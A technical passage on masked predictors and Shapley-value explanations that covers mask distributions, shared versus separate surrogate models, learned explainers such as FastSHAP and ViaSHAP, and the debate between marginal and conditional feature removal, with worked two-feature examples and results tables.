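A masked predictor uses the same parameters for every subset of inputs. If it isn't flexible enough to fit them all, improving its fit on one subset reduces its accuracy on another, and the mask distribution determines which subset it fits better.

The table shows the trade-off for the weighted-sum model from the two-feature example, trained with the second feature either hidden or visible. It gives the model's best outputs under squared error for three mask distributions.

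| Share of steps that hide the second feature | Output when the first feature is 1 and the second is hidden (correct: 0.90) | Output for (1, 0) with both visible (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

When the second feature is hidden more often, the output for partial inputs comes close to the right value, but the output for this complete input gets worse. A fully flexible model would give 0.90 and 0 in all three rows.

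In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) measured how sharing one model across feature subsets affects accuracy in practice. They estimated conditional marginalisation of existing models for every subset of features, using either a separate model for each subset or one surrogate for all of them. The score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the existing model's output on the complete input. Part of each score is unavoidable but the same for every method on a given dataset, so a lower score means a better estimate. Each cell in the table gives the score with separate models, followed by the score with one shared model of the same type.

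| Type of model | Age of sea snails (8 features) | Diabetes progression (10 features) | Wine quality (11 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.581 / 2.770 | 0.126 / 0.165 | 0.146 / 0.162 |
| Sum of smooth curves | 1.299 / 2.557 | 0.126 / 0.168 | 0.124 / 0.145 |
| Boosted trees | 1.213 / 1.348 | 0.135 / 0.140 | 0.082 / 0.108 |
| Random forest | 1.259 / 1.311 | 0.143 / 0.143 | 0.071 / 0.085 |

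Sharing raised the error in every case but one, where it made no difference. On the snail data, the increase was largest for rigid models, with the linear model's error rising by 75% and the random forest's by 4%. The shared linear model has the same form as the weighted sum above, with one coefficient per feature and a constant that changes with the mask. These results agree with Covert and colleagues' expectation that separate models give the best approximation.

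Training a separate model for each subset of features is difficult because there are so many subsets. Excluding the empty and full subsets, 8 features require 254 models and 14 features require 16,382. For a census dataset with 14 features, training the separate boosted trees took 35 days of processor time, while training a single neural network took 3.5 days.

### Few examples for each subset

Separate models can each use the whole training set, whereas a masked predictor is trained on each example under only some of the masks. In 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, training draws ten million masks. With 11 features, each of the 2,048 masks comes up about 4,900 times on average. With 20 features, each comes up about ten times, and with 30 features at least 99% of the masks never appear. The network's output for a subset then depends on what it learned from similar subsets.

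Jethani and colleagues checked how well this works with 11 features. For each of the artificial datasets Syn4 to Syn6, they trained 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of the features, and used them in place of EVAL-X to score the selections of four methods. Each cell gives the AUROC from EVAL-X, followed by the AUROC from the separate models.

| Selections by | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
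| REAL-X | 0.774 / 0.798 | 0.804 / 0.807 | 0.873 / 0.876 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 / 0.773 | 0.773 / 0.777 | 0.867 / 0.870 |
| INVASE | 0.740 / 0.767 | 0.783 / 0.788 | 0.868 / 0.870 |
| L2X | 0.742 / 0.759 | 0.771 / 0.776 | 0.848 / 0.849 |

EVAL-X scored every selection too low, by at most 0.005 on Syn5 and Syn6 and by 0.011 to 0.027 on Syn4. Jethani and colleagues describe the trend among the methods as conserved. This is true of REAL-X, which ranks first on all three datasets under both evaluators, although its lead on Syn4 grows from 0.012 under EVAL-X to 0.025 under the separate models. The order of the other methods is less stable. On Syn4, L2X scores slightly higher than INVASE under EVAL-X but lower under the separate models, and BASE-X's lead over INVASE shrinks from 0.022 to 0.006. Differences of 0.01 to 0.02 between methods may therefore come from the evaluator.

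The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the equality. The separate models are themselves estimates from 10,000 examples. Also, the AUROC depends only on how a model orders the cases, so close agreement in AUROC doesn't establish that the probabilities are right. A predictor that halved every probability would get the same score.

### Subsets that training never shows

With many features, training may never include large groups of subsets. Coin-toss masks over the 784 pixels of a digit image show 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A selection of 40 pixels is $(392 - 40)/14 \approx 25$ standard deviations below the average, and a coin-toss mask shows so few with probability less than $10^{-168}$. Jethani and colleagues trained for 500 passes through 60,000 digits, using 30 million masks. The sparsest of these would typically show about 316 pixels. A predictor could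 therefore be wrong about every mask with fewer than 300 pixels without any visible effect on its training loss or its loss on new images masked in the same way.

The alternative described earlier, which draws a new probability $u$ of showing each feature for every example, makes all counts of visible features equally likely. With $d$ features, the probability of showing exactly $k$ is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{d}{k}\,u^k(1-u)^{d-k}\,du = \frac{1}{d+1}.$$

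Of 30 million masks over 784 pixels, about 38,000 would show exactly 40 pixels and about 1.6 million would show 40 or fewer.

This puts subsets of the right size into the training data, but they may not contain the kinds of pixels the selector chooses. A selector may place all 40 pixels on the strokes of the digit. If the strokes cover 100 of the 784 pixels, a random 40-pixel mask shows about five stroke pixels, and the chance that all 40 land on the strokes is around $10^{-39}$. The predictor still has to extrapolate to the selector's masks, although the masks it was trained on hide a similar number of pixels.

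Uniform sizes also have a drawback. There are far more middle-sized subsets than small ones, so each middle-sized subset is drawn less often. With 11 features, tossing a coin for each feature gives every subset a probability of 0.049%. Under uniform sizes, each single feature has a probability of 0.76%, each set of three 0.051% and each set of five 0.018%. The correct selections in Syn4 to Syn6 have three or five features, so coin tosses are a reasonable choice there. On images, where a useful selection may be a small fraction of the pixels, the case for uniform sizes is much stronger.

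Olsen and colleagues tested two neural surrogates with different mask distributions. One follows Frye and colleagues and draws masks with the weights from the Shapley formula, which give a nearly empty or nearly full subset a much higher probability than any one middle-sized subset. The other decides whether to mask each feature by a coin toss and also trains on the opposite of each mask, so every feature is visible in one of the two copies. The coin-toss network did better in most simulations and on all the real datasets.

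This comparison does not cleanly show that training with coin-toss masks works better, because the networks differed in other ways. The coin-toss network received the mask as an extra input, while the other had only an out-of-range value to mark missing features, and their architectures also differed. For real data, the score gives every subset equal weight, as coin tosses do, so it favours the network trained on coin tosses. An experiment that changed only the mask distribution and scored the results on the subsets that a selector picks would be more informative.

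### Tests with a known right answer

The exact conditional distributions of real data are unknown, so Olsen and colleagues also simulated data for which they could calculate them. Each input had eight normally distributed features, and the correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted models to 1,000 examples and explained the outputs for 250 others. They measured error as the average distance between the estimated and true Shapley values, which combine the outputs for all subsets of features into one score per feature.

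Methods that assumed normally distributed data were usually the most accurate, and that assumption was correct here. Surrogates were mostly less accurate than the better separate models. In the simplest simulation, where the label was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, surrogates and marginal marginalisation were the least accurate methods whenever the features were correlated. The coin-toss network was generally the best surrogate, but a shared random forest matched or beat it when the features interacted in more complicated ways.

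Marginal marginalisation became more competitive with only 100 training examples and fell further behind with 5,000 or more. It doesn't require learning a conditional distribution, so with little data its systematic error can be smaller than the random error of a method that does.

On real data, the comparison with other ways of removing features is mixed. The generative model in the table fills in plausible values for the missing features.

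| Dataset | Best separate models | Generative model | Coin-toss network | Marginal marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snails | 1.185 | 1.180 | 1.192 | 9.144 |
| Diabetes | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.196 |
| Wine | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| Census | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.041 |

On the snail data, where the measurements are strongly correlated, the network came within about 1% of the best score, while marginal marginalisation was nearly eight times worse. On the census data, the network did slightly worse than marginal marginalisation, even though it was trained to predict the conditional value. The numerical census features are almost uncorrelated, so marginal marginalisation loses little by ignoring the relations between them. The gap of 0.004 was also measured on only 162 test cases.

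On the census data, the network's average squared error exceeds that of the separate boosted trees by 0.019. The unavoidable part of the error is the same for both, so the network's avoidable error must be at least 0.019, apart from sampling noise. This corresponds to a typical miss of at least 0.14 in the predicted probability of a high income, which is large enough to change a feature's apparent importance.

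The network does worse partly because it is a different type of model from the ones being explained. Those were a random forest for the wine data and boosted trees for the census data, and their outputs jump at thresholds, which networks tend to smooth over. A shared random forest scored 0.085 on the wine data, much closer to the separate forests than the network was. Olsen and colleagues recommend an estimator of the same form as the model being explained.

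### Tabular foundation models

A newer approach avoids training for each subset by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. The user gives it the training rows of a new table together with the cases to predict, and it returns the predictions in a single run, without changing its weights.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used it to estimate conditional marginalisation for existing models, in several ways:

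- For separate estimates, they deleted the hidden columns from the table and ran TabPFN on the rest, once for each subset.
- For a "direct" surrogate, they supplied complete training rows and marked features as missing only in the cases to predict.
- For an "augmented" surrogate, they also supplied training rows with features missing, in equal numbers for every subset.
- In a variant of the augmented surrogate, they prepared a different set of rows for each subset size.

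The separate estimates need no mask and share nothing fitted to this dataset, so they avoid the compromise between subsets. The augmented surrogate again has too few examples. Olsen and Christensen used at most 50,000 rows, which with eight features leaves about 197 for each of the 254 subsets. Preparing rows separately for each subset size raises this to 714 for subsets of four features, the most common size. The direct surrogate gets no masked examples from the dataset and relies on TabPFN's built-in handling of missing values.

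They repeated one of the hardest simulations from the 2023 comparison, with eight correlated features and several interactions. Methods that assumed normal data again did best, but got notably worse when the data followed a skewed distribution. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, TabPFN's estimates were more accurate than those of the generative methods. Across all their simulated and real datasets, TabPFN was the best method in most cases and only marginally worse in the others, at a fraction of the running time. It was again weaker on models with jumps, for which tree-based estimators were slightly better.

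This weakens the practical case for a single masked network on small tables, because separate estimates no longer require thousands of training runs. They still require one run per subset, however. Olsen and Christensen used only datasets with few enough features to go through every subset, which isn't possible for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

### Masked training of language models

Some language models, such as RoBERTa, can already handle missing words because they were originally trained to guess them. But that training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the words, and a model may lose this ability when it is trained further on complete texts for a particular task.

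In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) changed this further training. They left half of the texts in each batch complete, and for each of the others they drew a masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and hid that share of the words. This is the uniform-size distribution with extra weight on the mask that hides nothing. The extra weight protects accuracy on complete texts.

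Masking half of the texts during training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts in any of 16 classification datasets. It needed up to about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary training, and the larger version of RoBERTa failed to train in up to three of five runs on two artificial datasets. When every text was masked, accuracy fell and training often failed to converge.

It is harder to establish whether the outputs for partial texts are right. When every word is missing, the best prediction depends only on how common each class is and on the length of the text. On these inputs, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class, while models trained with masking did at least about as well as the rule. This comparison tests only the choice of class when every word is missing. It doesn't show whether the probabilities are correct, either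 in that case or when only some words are missing.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked texts were unfamiliar to the network by comparing its internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. In the test texts, they hid the words that various importance measures had ranked highest, so the test bears directly on the problem of selected subsets. Only the models trained with masking consistently passed. A pass means that the test found no difference, though a small one may exist, and a model can still give wrong outputs on familiar inputs. But the result does suggest that uniform masking rates cover selected words in text better than the digit calculation might suggest. A large pretrained model also has more spare capacity than the small networks in the tabular experiments.

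Here the same model makes the predictions and accepts missing words, so there is no error from a surrogate imitating another model. However, the approach doesn't help explain a deployed model that can't be retrained.

### Masked training of image models

Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches hidden had stabilised its predictions, and Jain and colleagues also checked whether it improved tests of importance scores. They compared four rankings of the patches: LIME rankings from the model itself, from a copy trained with a different random start and from a vision transformer, plus a random ranking. When they removed the top-ranked patches, the ordinary ResNet-50's prediction changed about equally fast with all four rankings. The retrained network's prediction changed fastest with its own ranking, as it should if the ranking is valid.

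Retraining made little difference to a vision transformer that leaves out missing patches instead of blacking them out. Jain and colleagues conclude that such a model needs no retraining for this purpose, so researchers can test the original model instead of a retrained one.

A model's predictions can be stable without matching conditional marginalisation. As more of an image is removed, the correct probabilities should move towards the overall class frequencies, and sometimes the most likely class should change. A model that kept its original answer until the last patch was removed would be perfectly stable but far too confident. The transformer's stability is good evidence that blank patches don't distort its predictions, but weaker evidence that its probabilities for half an image are correct, since it wasn't trained to produce them.

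More recent image models use masking to ignore misleading backgrounds. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) trained a selector that processes the whole image and a predictor that receives only the selected patches. The predictor blocks all exchange of information with the other patches. The table compares this model with a vision transformer that processes the whole image, on photographs of 200 bird species and on the same kind of birds with misleading backgrounds.

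| Model | Original photographs | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Selected patches | 90.1–90.6% | 86.1–86.2% |
| Selected patches, simpler selector | 90.3% | 80.2% |

Selecting patches lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs and raised it by almost 18 points on the altered ones. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, from 84.6% to 84.3%.

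But these networks train jointly, so the predictor sees only masks that depend on the image. Its best output is $p(y \mid x_S, M = m)$, and the outline of the selected region may help to identify the bird even when the pixels outside it are hidden. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that joint training can encode the class in the selection. They add training terms that push the selector towards coherent parts of an object, which limits how the selection can encode the class but doesn't prevent it. The simpler selector in the last row lacks these terms. It is no less accurate on ordinary photographs, and its poorer selections become apparent only when the background changes.

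## Turning a masked predictor into importance scores

For an input with twenty features, a masked predictor can give more than a million outputs, one for each subset of features. To see which features matter, we need to summarise these outputs. The most common summaries are the drop in the output when one feature is hidden, the smallest subset that suffices for the prediction, and the Shapley value. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new explanation methods by combining existing summaries, removal rules and measured outputs.

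### Three summaries of the same outputs

We write $v(S)$ for the masked predictor's probability of label 1 when only the features in $S$ are visible. In the two-feature dataset, the features agree in 90% of cases and the label is 1 only when both are 1. For the input (1, 1), an ideal masked predictor outputs 0.45 with nothing visible, 0.9 with either feature visible, and 1 with both.

Hiding one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.9, so each feature has a drop of 0.1. The smallest sufficient subset contains both features, because no smaller subset gives the same probability as the full input. (With a penalty of 0.2 per feature, as in the earlier example, either feature alone would be the best selection.)

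The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Applied to a model, it adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

If the first feature is added first, it raises the output from 0.45 to 0.9. If it is added second, it raises the output from 0.9 to 1. Its Shapley value is therefore $(0.45 + 0.10)/2 = 0.275$, and the second feature gets the same. The two values add up to 0.55, the whole rise from 0.45 to 1. Shapley values always add up to the whole change in output, a property called efficiency. The two drops from removing each feature alone add up to only 0.2, because each feature largely makes up for the absence of the other.

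The table adds the input (1, 0), whose label is 0. A negative number means that the feature lowers the probability of label 1.

| | (1, 1): first feature | (1, 1): second feature | (1, 0): first feature | (1, 0): second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when hidden | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| In the smallest sufficient subset | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 | −0.675 |

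For (1, 0), the second feature alone determines the label, so hiding the first doesn't change the prediction, and the smallest subset leaves it out. The first feature still has a Shapley value of 0.225, because its value of 1 is evidence for label 1 when the second feature is unknown. The 0.225 therefore doesn't measure the effect of deleting the first feature from the full input.

### Shapley values from a regression

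An image divided into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ subsets, so nobody can apply the formula directly. KernelSHAP, a popular method from 2017, uses the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution of a regression problem. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\big)^2\Big]$$

among all scores that add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\emptyset)$. The subsets come from the Shapley kernel, which gives a subset of size $k$ a probability proportional to

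$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}, \qquad 0 < k < d.$$

With two features, the kernel draws each feature alone half the time. For (1, 0), the first feature alone changes the output by 0.45 and the second alone by −0.45, but the scores must add up to −0.45. The best compromise lowers both values by 0.225, which gives scores of 0.225 and −0.675, as in the table.

KernelSHAP approximates the average with a sample of subsets. It runs the model for every sampled subset, often thousands of times in total, and starts again for each new input.

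### FastSHAP

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to solve all these regressions at once. The network, called the explainer, receives the complete input $x$ and a class $y$ and outputs a score for every feature. Its objective is the same squared error, averaged over inputs and classes as well as subsets:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,S}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

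One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input, a class and a subset from the Shapley kernel.
2. Run the explainer on the complete input to get its scores.
3. Add an equal amount to every score so that they have the right total.
4. Run the masked predictor on the subset, on no features and on all features.
5. Compare the change in its output with the sum of the scores in the subset, and update the explainer.

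No step requires a known Shapley value. With enough data and a flexible enough explainer, minimising this loss gives exact Shapley values for almost every input. Step 3 never moves the scores further from the true values. To make the updates less noisy, Jethani and colleagues also use 32 to 64 subsets per input in their experiments on tabular data and pair each subset with its complement.

By default, the masked predictor is a surrogate for the model under study. Jethani and colleagues also draw its training subsets from the Shapley kernel, which excludes the empty and full subsets. Every explainer update uses the predictor's outputs for both, so two of the most important outputs depend on how well the predictor generalises from other subsets.

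On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of one run of FastSHAP, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. The reference values came from running KernelSHAP until it converged on the same masked predictor, so these figures measure how well the explainer solves the regression, regardless of how good the masked predictor is.

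Converged Shapley values took too much computation for photographs, so Jethani and colleagues instead removed the top-ranked regions and measured how fast an evaluator's accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average accuracy during removal was 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.52 for the next-best method, where lower is better. When they added regions instead, KernelSHAP with the same surrogate scored 0.86 and FastSHAP scored 0.78, where higher is better. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so at least one of them was noticeably inaccurate.

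FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 of these photographs, while KernelSHAP with the surrogate took 460 minutes. But training took 694 minutes for FastSHAP and 362 for KernelSHAP's surrogate, so FastSHAP saves time overall only after about 700 explanations. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies the idea to networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations, concedes that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model.

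### The version for vision transformers

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) adapt FastSHAP to networks that process an image as 196 patches. They hide a patch by blocking all attention to it, since attention is how patches exchange information. They first fine-tune the classifier on partly hidden images, drawing the number of visible patches uniformly, and then fine-tune a second transformer as the explainer.

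They also prove a bound on the explainer's error. If $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss of the exact Shapley values $\phi^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(\theta) - \phi^* \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}.$$

The bound grows slowly with the number of features. With 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is only about 5.9. The bound is exact for the two-feature input (1, 1), where scores of $0.275 + \varepsilon$ and $0.275 - \varepsilon$ raise the loss by $\varepsilon^2$ and both sides equal $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. The bound is harder to use in practice because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is usually unknown and above zero. In this example, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is about 0.031 because no pair of scores can reproduce all the outputs.

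Covert and colleagues compared the explainer with ten other methods on ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs, and on X-rays of bones and joints. The table gives the average probability of the true class as patches are added or removed in order of importance.

| | Photographs, adding (higher is better) | Photographs, removing (lower is better) | X-rays, adding | X-rays, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
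| Learned Shapley values | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Best other method | 0.977 | 0.779 | 0.957 | 0.537 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

This comparison favours the learned values, because the explainer had learned the Shapley values of the same classifier that scored them. But the explainer also did best with a separately trained evaluator. When Covert and colleagues retrained on images without the important patches, several other methods did better. They attribute this to information leaking through the shape of the removed region, which also affects ROAR. When they retrained without information about where each patch belongs, the learned values again gave the fastest fall when few patches were removed. They estimate that one run of the explainer is as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 model evaluations.

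### Keeping the predictor fixed

FastSHAP and its vision version finish training the masked predictor before they train the explainer. The explainer's parameters $\theta$ appear in the loss only through the scores, so updating them can't change $v(S)$. The subsets come from a fixed distribution, so the scores don't affect the masks either. A jointly trained selector can encode the label in its masks because the predictor learns from them, but the explainer can lower its loss only by getting closer to the Shapley values of the frozen predictor.

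The explainer inherits the predictor's errors. Suppose that for (1, 1) the masked predictor outputs 0.8 instead of 0.9 when only the first feature is visible. This one error moves 0.05 of credit from the first feature to the second, making their Shapley values 0.225 and 0.325. The values still add up to 0.55, so checking the total would not reveal the error. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained similar pairs of networks on small games with known exact values and found that errors in the masked model clearly carried over to the scores.

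Newer methods differ in whether they keep this separation. *FW-Shapley* (2025), which estimates a weighted form of the Shapley value, uses the same kind of surrogate as FastSHAP. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) instead merges the predictor and the explainer into one network, ViaSHAP, which outputs one score per feature and sums the scores to make its prediction. Its training loss is the prediction error plus $\beta$ times the regression error of the scores.

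In this design, training can change the predictor to fit its scores. Suppose hidden features take the value 0. An accurate predictor then outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 when either feature is hidden, so scores of 0.5 each differ from both single-feature outputs by 0.5. The network can reduce that error by becoming less accurate on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only complete inputs enter the prediction error, so training does not push the outputs for partial inputs towards $p(y \mid x_S)$.

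This trade-off did little visible harm. On 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as XGBoost, and better than the same network without the score term. Its scores were also closer to the converged Shapley values than FastSHAP's. However, the predictions being explained were ViaSHAP's own, and it had been trained to make them fit its scores. Raising $\beta$ made the scores more accurate, but the experiments don't show how much of this came from better estimation and how much from a predictor that was easier to explain.

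*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent successor, Seq2SHAP, which explains models that answer questions about images. It freezes the model, hides words and image regions by blocking attention, and trains an explainer on Shapley estimates from 512 stored subsets per example. The frozen model was not specially trained with masks, so its outputs may not match conditional marginalisation. Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets.

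Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the Shapley values into a measure of how far the text pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the image. The measure from Seq2SHAP correlated at about 0.99 with the one from KernelSHAP. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned eight models to lower this measure, using exact Shapley values for the whole text and the whole image. Accuracy on a test with deliberately unusual images was on average 4.5 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. For one model, though, the measure fell from −0.03 to −0.52 while accuracy fell from 62.6% to 62.2%.

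### Credit for a feature the model never uses

A perfect masked predictor and a perfect explainer would still leave a dispute about the target. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional marginalisation is the wrong way to drop features from a model. In their example, two fair bits always agree and the model copies the first. Seeing only the second bit is then enough to know the output, so conditional marginalisation gives

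$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = x_1.$$

If the two bits always agree and both are 1, conditional marginalisation gives each a Shapley value of 0.25, although the model ignores the second bit. Marginal marginalisation gives the first bit 0.5 and the second 0. If the bits agree in only 90% of cases, conditional marginalisation still gives the second bit 0.2.

They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, one should therefore set it to a value and draw the others from their overall distribution, since setting one input doesn't change the others. Observing the value instead shifts the expected values of the other inputs, so the score mixes their effects with that of the input being measured.

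They also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal marginalisation came closer to the correct scores than conditional marginalisation did. But they defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore illustrate that definition and can't show which of the two rules is better.

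Frye and colleagues make the opposing point that when two models agree on all realistic data, only the marginal rule can score them differently. Three different models fit the two bits perfectly, and the table gives their Shapley values when both bits are 1.

| Model | Marginal rule: first / second bit | Conditional rule: first / second bit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first bit | 0.5 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
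| Copies the second bit | 0 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Multiplies the two | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

A bank that must show that its model ignores an applicant's sex needs to distinguish between such models, but a scientist who wants to know what can be learned about the label from the data does not.

The objection applies more to surrogates than to masked predictors used in practice. If a hospital's predictor must work when a blood test is missing, it actually relies on whichever correlated measurement remains, and that measurement should get credit. A surrogate only stands in for a model that always receives every feature.

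### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general, because marginal scores describe a particular model while conditional scores describe the relationships in the data.

They show how correlation moves credit in the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the marginal Shapley values are always 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have correlation $\rho$, the conditional values work out as

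$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the second and third features share their credit equally.

They argue for the marginal rule using a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, set the top features to their averages one after another, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was certain in advance for their linear model, because a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average. An applicant who was refused a loan may well find that number useful. However, the test assumes that changing one feature leaves the rest alone, whereas a person who pays off a debt may also change their credit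 score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for such effects by splitting a feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part, but this requires knowing how the features causally affect one another.

Chen and colleagues found evidence for the conditional rule using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal Shapley values, because the model had dropped some of the 40 in favour of correlated genes.

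This result supports sharing credit among correlated features more than it supports the conditional rule. Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement from marginal Shapley values by switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional rule took six hours.

Conditional scores can credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which was not an input, received credit under the conditional rule because it correlates with the inputs. An auditor could apply the same calculation to a sensitive feature that the designers left out, though any feature correlated with the inputs gets some credit.

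The dispute remains open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the removal rule is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods and notes that the two rules coincide only when features are independent. When features are dependent, the rules can still agree on individual inputs by symmetry. In the two-feature dataset, both give each feature 0.275 for (1, 1), but for (1, 0) the marginal rule gives 0.025 and −0.475 instead of 0.225 and −0.675.

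FastSHAP, a learned explainer, works with either rule. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses this flexibility to compare definitions of the Shapley value using the same type of explainer for each, so that differences between estimation algorithms don't distort the comparison.

### Duplicated features

When two features carry exactly the same information, the three summaries disagree. Suppose a database stores one decisive blood test twice. Hiding just one copy changes nothing, so both have a drop of zero and look useless. Conditional Shapley values give each copy half of the credit. With ten copies, each would get a tenth, and the test could rank below a much less informative measurement that appears only once. Hiding all the copies together, as if they were one feature, avoids both problems.

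The smallest sufficient subset contains one copy, but it can be either one. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the copies, then

$$p(y \mid x_1) = p(y \mid x_2) = p(y \mid x_1, x_2),$$

so each copy alone is sufficient and neither subset is smaller. A selector pays the same penalty $\lambda$ whichever it reveals.

Training settles the tie by accident. Suppose the label is equally often 0 and 1, the test determines it, and the predictor outputs the correct conditional probabilities. If the selector reveals the copies with independent probabilities $a$ and $b$, its average cost is

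$$\lambda(a + b) + 0.69\,(1-a)(1-b).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, always revealing one copy and never the other gives a total loss of 0.1. The best selector that treats the copies equally reveals each with probability 0.86 and gives a total loss of 0.19. Training therefore favours picking one copy. The random starting values and sampled masks determine which, so a second run may pick the other.

In joint training, the selector can also use the tie to encode the value of a hidden feature. It can reveal the first copy when that feature is 1 and the second when it is 0. The penalty is the same either way, and the selector still picks a relevant test for every patient. Independent masks remove the benefit of this encoding, but the choice between the copies is still arbitrary.
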